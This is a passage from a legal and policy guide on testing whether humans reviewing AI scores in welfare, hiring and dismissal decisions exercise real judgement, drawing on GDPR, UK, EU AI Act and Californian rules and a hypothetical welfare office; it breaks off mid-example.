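# How to test whether an AI-assisted decision leaves real human judgement in place

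## The four conditions and the rules that call for them

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview and who loses a job. Usually the system supplies an output, such as a score, a flag, a ranking or a drafted letter, and a person (the reviewer) formally makes the decision by signing it. The signature on such an AI-assisted decision doesn't show whether the reviewer judged the case or only approved the system's output.

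Under European and Californian law, some duties apply only when no human took a meaningful part in the decision. A person who has lost an income also has an interest in knowing whether anybody looked at the case first. An assessor therefore has to check, and may be an auditor, a regulator, a court or a compliance officer. The assessor examines how an organisation reaches its decisions but does not decide the cases again.

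A hypothetical welfare office receives 1,000 applications a month. An AI system scores each one for irregularity (signs of false or inconsistent information) and flags 135. A caseworker then decides whether to suspend payment on each flagged application. She is recorded as making 135 decisions a month, and the assessor wants to know how many of them she made using her own judgement.

### Four conditions

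For a decision to count as the caseworker's own, four things have to be true.

1. Reconstruction: she can establish which inputs, rules and factors produced this output.
2. Comprehension: she understands what the output means, how reliable it is and when it fails.
3. Realistic departure: she has the authority, time, information and freedom from penalty to decide otherwise.
4. Engagement: she weighed this case on its merits before deciding, and there is evidence that she did.

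No single statute or paper seems to list all four conditions. Most come from legislators and regulators, and the rest come from research on human oversight. These sources disagree about which conditions are necessary.

A process can satisfy any three of the conditions and still fail the fourth. Suppose the office bought its system from a vendor that provides only a score. The caseworker knows how often the scores are wrong and for which sorts of applicant, she can overrule them freely, and she reads every file with care. But nothing available to her shows that this man's score rose sharply because the system matched him to the payroll record of someone with the same name. She can weigh the score against the file but can't check how the system reached it, so the process fails the reconstruction condition.

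In another case, her screen lists every input and its weight but doesn't explain the scale. She takes a score of 90 to mean a 90% chance of fraud. It actually means that the application looks more irregular than 90% of the others, and the chance of fraud could be far lower. Comprehension fails here, so she gives the score too much weight even though she is diligent.

Realistic departure fails when a caseworker fully understands the score and thinks a payment should continue, but the office makes it too hard for her to act on that judgement. She can suspend a flagged payment with one click, but to release it she must write a two-page justification and get a supervisor's countersignature. Her monthly appraisal also counts releases against her, so she suspends the payment even though she has the formal power to release it. Finally, engagement fails when a caseworker has good information, good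 training and the freedom to depart from the score, but approves forty suspensions in ten minutes without opening a file.

The conditions are less independent than they appear in these examples. A reviewer who cannot find out what went into a score will have trouble learning when it fails, and one who is penalised for every disagreement will eventually stop reading the files. An assessor has reason to examine engagement last, because failures in the earlier conditions often explain why it is absent.

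Reconstruction requires the caseworker to know what produced a score. An irregularity score mostly recombines facts about the applicant that are already on record somewhere. Some of those facts may be wrong, and the caseworker may be the only person placed to notice. She also needs to know whether the score rests on the late payslip she has just read in the file, because otherwise she will count it twice. Of the four conditions, a sceptic would most likely drop this one, since doctors act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry of the assay. That comparison is fair for a system that measures something new about the applicant, which an irregularity score mostly does not.

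None of the four conditions is about whether the decision was correct, because a caseworker who approves every recommendation will be right whenever the system is, and a careful caseworker will sometimes be wrong.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Two phenomena explain why the conditions fail so readily in practice, and people often run them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. The term comes from research on aviation in the 1990s, much of it by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's recommendation although other information shows it is wrong, as when a caseworker suspends a payment even though a payslip in the file clears the applicant. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the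 system did not point it out, as when a caseworker assumes an application is in order only because it was not flagged. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If that is right, an office cannot meet its duty by telling caseworkers to stay critical.

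Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without considering whether they are right. It need not involve bias. A caseworker may distrust the system and still approve its flags because she has a quota or because she gets no credit for overriding them. Someone with automation bias may read each file for twenty minutes and still be persuaded by the score. More time therefore helps the caseworker with the quota but may do little for the one who trusts the score too much.

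An employment case illustrates that giving supervisors the power to override a system does not show whether, or how often, they use it. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay that draws on reporting by The Verge, describes a 2018 letter from a lawyer for Amazon to the US National Labor Relations Board about the company's productivity tracking. According to the letter, the system automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon disputed that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. A spokesperson said that roughly 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

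### The European Union: Article 22 and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The article does not specify what a human must do for a decision to fall outside it. Read literally, "solely" would let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee approve each automated decision without reviewing it.

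The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, wrote in its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making (WP251) that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

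That wording covers engagement and the authority part of realistic departure. "Competence" plausibly covers comprehension too, though the Working Party did not say what kind of competence it meant. Reconstruction is harder to find, because "all the relevant data" more naturally describes the applicant's file than how a score works. WP251 is guidance and does not bind courts. However, the EU's Court of Justice moved in a similar direction in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as itself a decision where a lender draws strongly on it.

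If the caseworker's role is only a token one, the office has been making solely automated decisions about benefits, which are unlawful unless an exception applies. For a public body, the exception would normally be a statute that authorises automated suspension and includes safeguards for the applicant. Fines for infringing Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though member states may limit or exclude fines on public authorities.

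The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, whether or not the decision is solely automated. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The welfare office therefore cannot avoid these duties by adding a caseworker to the process.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the Act's term), and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and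 authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Nearly all of this concerns what the overseer is able to do. On the bare wording of Article 14, a caseworker who understands the system, knows about automation bias and has the power to override it is a well-equipped overseer even if they never open a file. "Effectively" arguably has to include doing the job as well as being fit for it, and a court might agree, but the Act contains no express duty to weigh each case.

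These duties do not apply yet either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. After that, a provider or deployer in breach risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, again with national discretion over public authorities. A breach does not make the caseworker's decision an automated one. The GDPR still governs that question, so an office can breach one law while complying with the other.

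### The United Kingdom: Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one where "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

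What "meaningful" requires is the subject of draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator. The reviewer, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
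- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

This is the fullest statement of the conditions from any of the regulators. The terms "logic" and "factors" cover reconstruction, which WP251 barely mentions. The ICO also wants reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision about a person, not just in occasional spot checks. It wants organisations to record how the human took part. The human must be involved before the decision takes effect, and designing the system or merely entering the data does not count. Because profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge, organisations must also consider how heavily the decision relies on it.

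The draft's examples are less strict than its criteria. In one, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as late on a set number of occasions, and an HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, and it may well be right, since lateness is easy to verify and the manager can ask the employee for the reason. But the example omits what the review consisted of and whether the manager could in practice have declined to issue the warning, so an organisation that wants to do the minimum could rely on it.

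When the welfare office refuses access to a benefit, the decision has a legal effect. The draft also lists freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as a decision that can be significant, and suspending a payment closely resembles that. Whether the office is making automated decisions, as the statute defines them, therefore depends on whether the caseworker's involvement is meaningful. If it is not, the consequence is milder than in the EU. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the reform as taking the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The office may continue, provided that applicants can learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

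The prohibition still applies if a decision rests even partly on special category data, such as information about health. The office would then need either the applicant's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest condition and a contract or legal authorisation. This matters particularly for welfare, because a system that scores disability claims would very likely use such data.

The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the regulator had indicated that a final text would follow over the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. (By then the office had become the Information Commission, a change the ICO (2026) had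 announced for 30 September.) The older guidance remains available, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) commits the regulator to withdrawing it only when the final version appears. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is to come later. It is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to the Mondaq article, and on 9 November Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described it as forthcoming.

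An assessor working in the UK should therefore treat the five criteria as the regulator's considered view, not as settled law. The regulator is responding to a real shortcoming. The draft impact assessment issued with the guidance (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and Chambers reports the ICO's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably taking solely automated decisions.

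### California: two rules with different triggers

Much like Article 22, California's privacy regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) don't cover technology when a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking. Substantial replacement means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, and must review and analyse it along with other relevant information. She must also have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* also explains.

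These three parts correspond closely to comprehension, engagement and the authority element of realistic departure, but reconstruction does not appear. A reviewer given a bare score could satisfy all three if she knew how to read it and also looked at other material.

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, says in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that businesses using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would cover a private lender but not a public welfare office. A company that fails the human involvement test must give people notices and privacy rights that it could otherwise skip. National Law Review accurately presents sufficient human involvement as a way to avoid these "burdensome compliance activities". Companies therefore have a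 financial incentive to claim that a human decided.

Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers the discipline and dismissal of employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2027. Under the chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data that went into the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information" such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

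The word "or" apparently lets a reviewer corroborate a productivity score by looking at the same scanner logs that produced it. That would catch an arithmetical mistake but would not reveal that the worker had spent the idle minutes helping an injured colleague. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the enacted text does not. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators also replaced workers' draft right to a copy of twelve months of their own data with a right to a description of it.

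Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), read the statute as ruling out rubber-stamping. The duty to corroborate supports that reading, though "rubber-stamping" is their word and no court has ruled on the point. The statute also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over what it means. An employer that wants to argue it relied on a system only a little bears the burden of proof. Once the other side has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice, which will be hard without records. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and injunctions.

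### Which rule covers which condition

| Rule | Reconstruction | Comprehension | Realistic departure | Engagement | If the process fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 with WP251 | Barely implied | Implied by "competence" | Authority stated; time and penalty omitted | Stated | Decision is solely automated and unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR Article 22A with the ICO draft | Largely stated | Stated | Authority and discretion stated; time and penalty omitted | Stated, for every decision, with a record | Safeguards apply; stricter limits for special category data |
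| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Implied by the duty to enable correct interpretation | Stated | Power to override stated; time perhaps within "support" | Implied at most | Breach by provider or deployer; the decision keeps its status |
| California ADMT regulations | Omitted | Stated | Authority stated; time and penalty omitted | Stated | Technology comes under the ADMT duties |
| California SB 947 | Implied, as one way to corroborate | Implied | Implied: the employer may not use an output the reviewer rejects | Stated as corroboration | Employer may not use the output; civil penalties |

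Lawmakers and regulators require authority more readily than the other conditions, probably because it is the easiest to put in a job description. Hardly any of them mention time, and none of the five rules expressly protects a reviewer who disagrees with the system. SB 947 comes nearest. It forbids retaliation against employees for asserting their rights, and also for any action to "assist in any manner the enforcement of this part". A manager who refuses to corroborate a bad score might try to claim that protection, but the clause seems to have been written for the worker who has been disciplined.

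An organisation can therefore comply with the letter of most of these rules and still leave the caseworker in the position described earlier, with full authority on paper but penalised in appraisals for using it. An assessor will miss this by checking only what the applicable rule states. Checking all four conditions will sometimes reveal a failure that breaks no rule, which the assessor should report as a weakness in the process, separately from any finding of illegality.

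### Neighbouring lists in the research

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, contains the closest academic counterpart to the four conditions. It lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: epistemic access to the relevant aspects of the situation, causal power over the system and its effects, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access covers both reconstruction and comprehension. Causal power corresponds to the authority part of realistic departure.

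Self-control and fitting intentions have no direct counterpart among the four conditions, but they describe real differences between reviewers. An exhausted caseworker at the end of a shift may lack self-control, and one who sees her job as hitting a suspension target lacks fitting intentions. An assessor cannot easily inspect either, but can assess much of this indirectly through engagement, which means checking what the reviewer did in the case and what traces it left, such as opened files, a requested document, or reasons that mention information the system did not have. This loses some depth, since a well-meaning reviewer and a cynical one can leave identical traces. The advantage is that two assessors looking at the same office might reach the same answer.

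Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) approaches the problem from liability. It uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include humans "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" (quoted in SmarterArticles) in an otherwise completely automated process. Its cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Wagner's criteria for meaningful human agency include the time a person has for the task, their qualifications, their access to information and their authority to change the decision, so he covers more of realistic departure than most regulators do.

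Wagner argued that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply once a human rubber-stamps the result. This is too strong as a statement about EU law, because WP251 had already treated token involvement as no involvement a year before. It is more persuasive as a description of what happens in organisations, because the organisation itself first classifies the decision. If it records the caseworker's click as a human decision, nobody applies Article 22 until an outsider challenges the record, and an applicant who believes that a person considered her case has little reason to challenge it.

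A distinction from 2026 helps to sort both the lists and the laws. In some cases a human makes the decision, using the system's output as evidence, and there is no decision until they act. In others the system has already produced a decision, which stands unless a human corrects it. Article 22A calls for the first role, since it refers to "involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 14 of the AI Act fits the second, since it provides for powers to override and reverse.

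The welfare office could be either, depending on what its software does when it flags a case. If payment continues until the caseworker orders a suspension, she constitutes the decision, and the applicant still gets paid when she falls behind. If the flag itself stops the payment and her job is to release it, she corrects the system's decision, which stays in force while the file waits on her desk.

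## Finding the point at which the decision is made

If the AI's flag itself stops the payment, an assessor who watches the caseworker read files is watching the wrong step. The caseworker may read every page, but the applicant's payment stopped days earlier. The assessor's first job is therefore to write a sentence that identifies the decision being tested, naming the outcome, the person affected, the reviewer and when the decision is made. For the welfare office, the sentence might be "The caseworker who handles the flag decides, before the payment date, whether this applicant's payment stops."

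Each part of the sentence is there to prevent a mistake. An office asked about suspensions may describe the careful meeting where officials end a benefit permanently, which is a different outcome. It may describe how staff treat applicants in general, even though some applicants never reach a member of staff. It may point to an appeal, which comes after the rent was due. Or it may name a manager who signs a monthly list of suspensions without reading any of the files.

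*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, likewise warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision or its effect is more likely to misjudge whether a human took part "at the right point". The ICO also proposes a broad definition of "decision". Leiu reports that it begins with "a conclusion or outcome", so a step may count even if nobody in the organisation calls it a decision.

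A temporary measure can also count as a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations of drivers between 2020 and 2022. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) says the case covered a "temporary fraud waitlisting system" as well as deactivations based on ratings. A driver on a waiting list may get the account back but can't earn through it in the meantime. Uber says that it dropped both practices years ago and that its current policies include human review. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) says Uber has appealed, so the authority's decision may be overturned.

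### Tracing the path

Finding the right step takes three moves:

1. Draw the path from the first input to the effect on the person.
2. Mark every point where cases drop out or where the system ranks them.
3. At each mark, ask who could still change the result before it takes effect.

A diagram of the decision process should show what the software and staff actually do, and system logs are a better source for this than a procedure manual. The diagram should include rankings, because staff run out of time before they reach the bottom of the list. An employer who interviews only the top 20 of 400 ranked candidates has turned down the other 380, even though nobody explicitly rejected them.

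Organisations tend to describe such steps as administration. *When is a decision automated?* recounts a dispute over a "streaming" tool for visa applications in the UK. The government argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no judge tested that argument. An assessor would have asked how the treatment of applicants differed between streams. If applicants in one stream got quick approval and those in another got long scrutiny, the allocation was already part of the decision.

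The third step is to check only whether the case reaches a person in time. Whether that person has the authority and freedom to depart from the output is a later condition, and there is no point testing it if they never see the case.

European law handles multi-stage decisions badly. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, 2021) shows that a process can have adequate human input overall and still automate the outcome for some people. An early automated stage can also rule out results that no later human can restore, and a lawyer who looks only at the last step will miss this. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't settle which stage counts as the decision, or whether its effect must actually occur or only be possible. Mireille Hildebrandt's review of the paper for Jotwell gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. The estimate can inform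 decisions about insurance, housing or credit without falling under the rules on automated decisions, because a human takes the last step.

Whether anyone could have stepped in at a given point is a question of fact, so an assessor can answer it even if the law remains unsettled. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could extract clear, fair and consistent interpretations of the law for many realistic cases, and they may be right.

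### When the score is the decision: SCHUFA

The first time the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 22, the dispute was about the point at which the decision was made. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

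The data protection commissioner of Hesse took SCHUFA's side. OQ appealed, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision about a person, where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA's calculation was automated. They held that the score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because it played a determining role in whether the bank would lend. For this they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

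The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ, because it hadn't made the decision. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, since it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

The judgment is useful to an assessor because the pattern of outcomes was enough for the Court to find that the decision was made at a stage before the bank's. The Court never examined how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application.

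The Court's "almost all" was a finding about one practice, and it set no threshold, so an assessor can't say whether 80% would be enough. Nathan Genicot, writing for Verfassungsblog, points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank applies it as a cut-off and only information when another bank weighs it with other factors. Yet the scoring company must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions US law, which requires agencies to disclose scores however they are later used.

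It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The concern about a gap in protection depended on three parties being involved. A welfare office that both scores applicants and suspends payments could be made to explain the whole process, so that concern is weaker there. The argument about a determining role still applies without difficulty, and it seems to be the more important argument.

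### Why rejection can be automatic when selection is not

In hiring, one manager using one screen can make human decisions about some candidates and automated ones about others. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported decisions. They had told managers to look at candidates' suitability scores, usually on a dashboard, and to pick people for the next stage by hand. But the employers couldn't consistently show what kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

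The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, gives a case study of a manager using a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. She can see the rating and a copy of the candidate's answers. She was trained to review every candidate, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, perhaps looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated decisions.

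The manager weighs green candidates' scores and answers before she lets them through, and she could stop any of them because of factors that weren't part of the tool's rating. A red rating alone determines that a candidate is rejected, even though the manager clicks to reject them. The ICO doesn't classify the decisions about amber candidates, but on its reasoning, two of them could receive legally different kinds of decision depending on whether the manager got round to reviewing them.

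In a contrasting example that passes, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult material such as CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person. The ICO says that low scorers need a real review too, but not that every candidate must get equal time.

The evidence is decent but limited. The employers volunteered, the ICO says the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation, and it gives no count to support its conclusion that many employers probably automate decisions. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are presumably more confident than average about their compliance, so compliance across all employers could well be worse. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A vendor's survey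 deserves less weight, but the result is consistent with the ICO's conclusion.

An assessor who samples only successful candidates would miss the problem. As Melt Strydom, a New Zealand consultant, explains in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (2026), a manager who signs off a shortlist doesn't see the names that never reached it.

### Designers and spot checks

The ICO explains that designing a tool doesn't count as human involvement in a decision, because design happens long before any decision about a real person and can't alter a specific outcome. Hiring managers and psychologists may have chosen what a hiring tool measures and debated for weeks how much weight to give "resourceful", but the psychologist who set that weight never read the candidate's answer.

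Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* describes an exception for systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. That makes sense when the rule settles every case and leaves nothing to evaluate. The distinction is fine, though, since the ICO also warns that even a simple system can make automated decisions. A welfare office that flags everyone who scores above 90 is doing more than applying a rule, although it might argue otherwise because a human chose the threshold. The scoring system still determines who is flagged by evaluating each person.

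Spot checks, which the draft guidance also rejects, fail for the simpler reason that they give individual judgement only to the applicants in the sample. If a supervisor re-examines 10 of the month's 135 flags, the other 125 stay as they were. Her check does provide valuable information about the system's errors, and Strydom sensibly advises weighting such samples towards rejections, because an accepted case reaches somebody who may catch the mistake.

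### When AI prepares the file

Facts as well as people can drop out before the reviewer makes a decision. Many offices now have an AI system that could summarise a long file, list the issues or draft the reasons before the reviewer starts. She can still decide either way, but if she reads only the summary, she won't know what it left out.

According to the ICO, an AI summary of a meeting usually falls outside the rules on automated decisions because it rarely has a significant effect on anyone. That is reasonable for a staff meeting, but a summary of an applicant's file that a caseworker reads just before stopping the applicant's income is closer to the credit score in SCHUFA, because it may determine the decision even though it is formally only a preparatory step.

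Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that this kind of help removes judgement from within. In English construction disputes, an adjudicator may face hundreds of pages and a 28-day deadline. An AI system that summarises those pages has to select which delays matter, which notices are central and how to paraphrase each side. Those choices frame the dispute before the adjudicator has thought about it, and people find such frames hard to set aside. With repetition, adjudicators lose both the incentive and the practical ability to work through the material independently. They go from writing decisions to editing them, and eventually only issue decisions that somebody else has made.

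Meliniotis therefore argues that AI should do only clerical work, or at most help to express conclusions that the adjudicator has already reached alone. It should not summarise submissions, identify issues, weigh evidence or generate the substance of the reasons. He doubts that asking the parties to approve the summary, as the American Arbitration Association does with its "AI Arbitrator", solves the problem, because people in a dispute seldom agree that a short summary captures their case.

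The obvious reply is that clerks and colleagues have always prepared files for the people who make decisions. Judges read their clerks' memos, and caseworkers rely on notes from whoever took the first phone call. Whoever writes these memos and notes selects and paraphrases the information. If having someone else select the information destroys judgement, there was little judgement to protect before AI.

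This reply is a good enough reason to reject a total ban. Meliniotis presents the framing effect as ordinary psychology and doesn't measure it, and an adjudicator hired for his personal judgement sets a demanding standard for an office that handles 1,000 applications a month. But clerks and AI systems differ in important ways. In answering the objection that human adjudicators are biased and opaque too, Meliniotis observes that human bias varies from person to person, while one system's bias repeats everywhere. The same holds for omissions. A clerk who tends to overlook late payslips affects only her own files, and a colleague may notice the habit. If the office's only summariser overlooks them, every caseworker misses them. However, an office can test a summariser against hundreds of original files, and few clerks would tolerate that much checking.

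The summary belongs on the map as a point where information is lost. The assessor can compare a few dozen files with their summaries and look for missing facts that could have changed the result. It also matters whether the caseworker could open the original file before she decided, and whether she had formed her own view before reading the one in the summary. If the summaries regularly omit decisive facts and nobody opens the originals, the caseworker is judging only the summary.

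### The path through the welfare office

Suppose the office also uses AI to summarise flagged files, and lists them with the highest score first. Payment continues until a caseworker orders a suspension.

| Point on the path | What happens there | Who could change the result in time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants to payroll records | A wrong match may raise a score | Nobody, unless the match appears in the file |
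| Score and threshold | 135 applications go to review and 865 do not | Nobody |
| Queue, highest score first | Some flagged applications wait | Whoever manages the queue |
| AI summary | Facts may drop out | The caseworker, if she opens the file |
| Suspension order | Payment stops or continues | The caseworker |

For the 135 applicants, the step to test is the suspension order, with the caseworker as reviewer, unless the flag stops payment automatically. In that case, if she reviews only 100 files before the payment date, the other 35 lose that month's payment because of the flag alone, however good her judgement is when she later reaches their files.

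The figures could also indicate that the decision is made earlier, when the case is flagged. If she suspends 131 of the 135, the flag leads to suspension in almost all cases, much like the low scores in SCHUFA. She may still have contributed, since the flags might be very accurate and she might have checked each one, but the assessor can't assume that she made the decision when she signed.

Whether a human decides the other 865 applications, which were not flagged, depends on what happens to them next. If a second caseworker works out each applicant's entitlement from the file, a human still decides, and the score only selected people for extra scrutiny. If payment continues without that work, software settled 865 of the month's 1,000 outcomes, and the office can claim human judgement in at most 13.5% of them.

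Applicants whom nobody reviews get paid here, whereas in the hiring case they lose the job. This is a far better way to distribute scarce attention. The assessor's notes should still mention the unflagged group, because an applicant with a wrong income record may receive too much for a year and then be told to repay the excess.

Whether the law's safeguards cover all 1,000 applicants depends on whether a possible effect is enough or an actual one is required, a question Binns and Veale raised. Every applicant could have lost a payment when the system scored them, but only the flagged ones came close. Inside Privacy reports that the UK draft encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can separate the people who will feel a significant effect from those who won't. An office that can't explain how its system affects the 865 has no basis for that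 confidence.

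## Can the reviewer reconstruct what the result rests on?

Under the first condition, the caseworker who signs a suspension order must be able to establish what produced the score in front of her. An office that claims she can do this might mean any of three things:

- Repetition: someone runs the same version of the system on the same inputs and gets the same output.
- Tracing: someone finds out which factors moved this output, and by how much.
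- Independent conclusion: someone reaches their own conclusion from the underlying file, without relying on the output.

Repetition is mostly a job for technicians. It shows that the office kept complete records and that the system produced the score on file. But a wrong input gives the same wrong score every time, so the caseworker needs tracing to notice the error, and the condition ordinarily requires tracing. An independent conclusion takes the most effort and can still leave the score unexplained. A caseworker may work out from the payslips that a man is entitled to his money without learning why the system flagged him.

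### Which decisions need which grade

Some decisions are simple enough for a reviewer to repeat. Frank Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, an essay on AI-drafted government decisions, gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light. The ticket doesn't need a full explanation because the video shows the offence. Pasquale would also accept automation for decisions such as fishing licences, if a person can hear an appeal soon afterwards, but he thinks such cases are relatively rare.

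Tracing a result back to the records behind it suits scores, flags and rankings that lead to a suspended payment, a refused loan or a rejected job application. These outputs mostly recombine existing records, any of which may be wrong.

The reviewer needs to reach an independent conclusion where people dispute the facts or a witness's credibility, and where the AI system drafts the whole decision. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google cloud service recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The department aimed to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the recommendation or revise it. Critics warned that a court hearing a later challenge could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a mistaken finding might go uncorrected. In five minutes, a referee could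 check that a draft reads sensibly but would struggle to form a view of a contested hearing.

Australian judges have required something close to an independent conclusion. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had a statutory duty to consider people's representations about a sacred site, and he relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel held that a "mere summary" could not suffice, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. The duty came from the wording of one statute, so it doesn't bind welfare offices in general. Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make the minister in a later case read all 700 pages of submissions, provided he considers the core arguments himself. That seems about right for a caseworker too. She should read the documents that the outcome depends on, and she needs at least an index of the full file to identify them.

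### One applicant's score

Suppose the welfare office's score is a sum of points, and the system flags anyone with 55 or more. An applicant called Elena moved flat in March and told the population register at once. She applied for the benefit in April. The scoring system still uses a copy of the register from January.

| Factor | What the system found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Form does not match the register copy | 30 |
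| Income | Form is 6% below the payroll record | 15 |
| Bank account | Changed in the last 90 days | 15 |
| History | First application | 10 |
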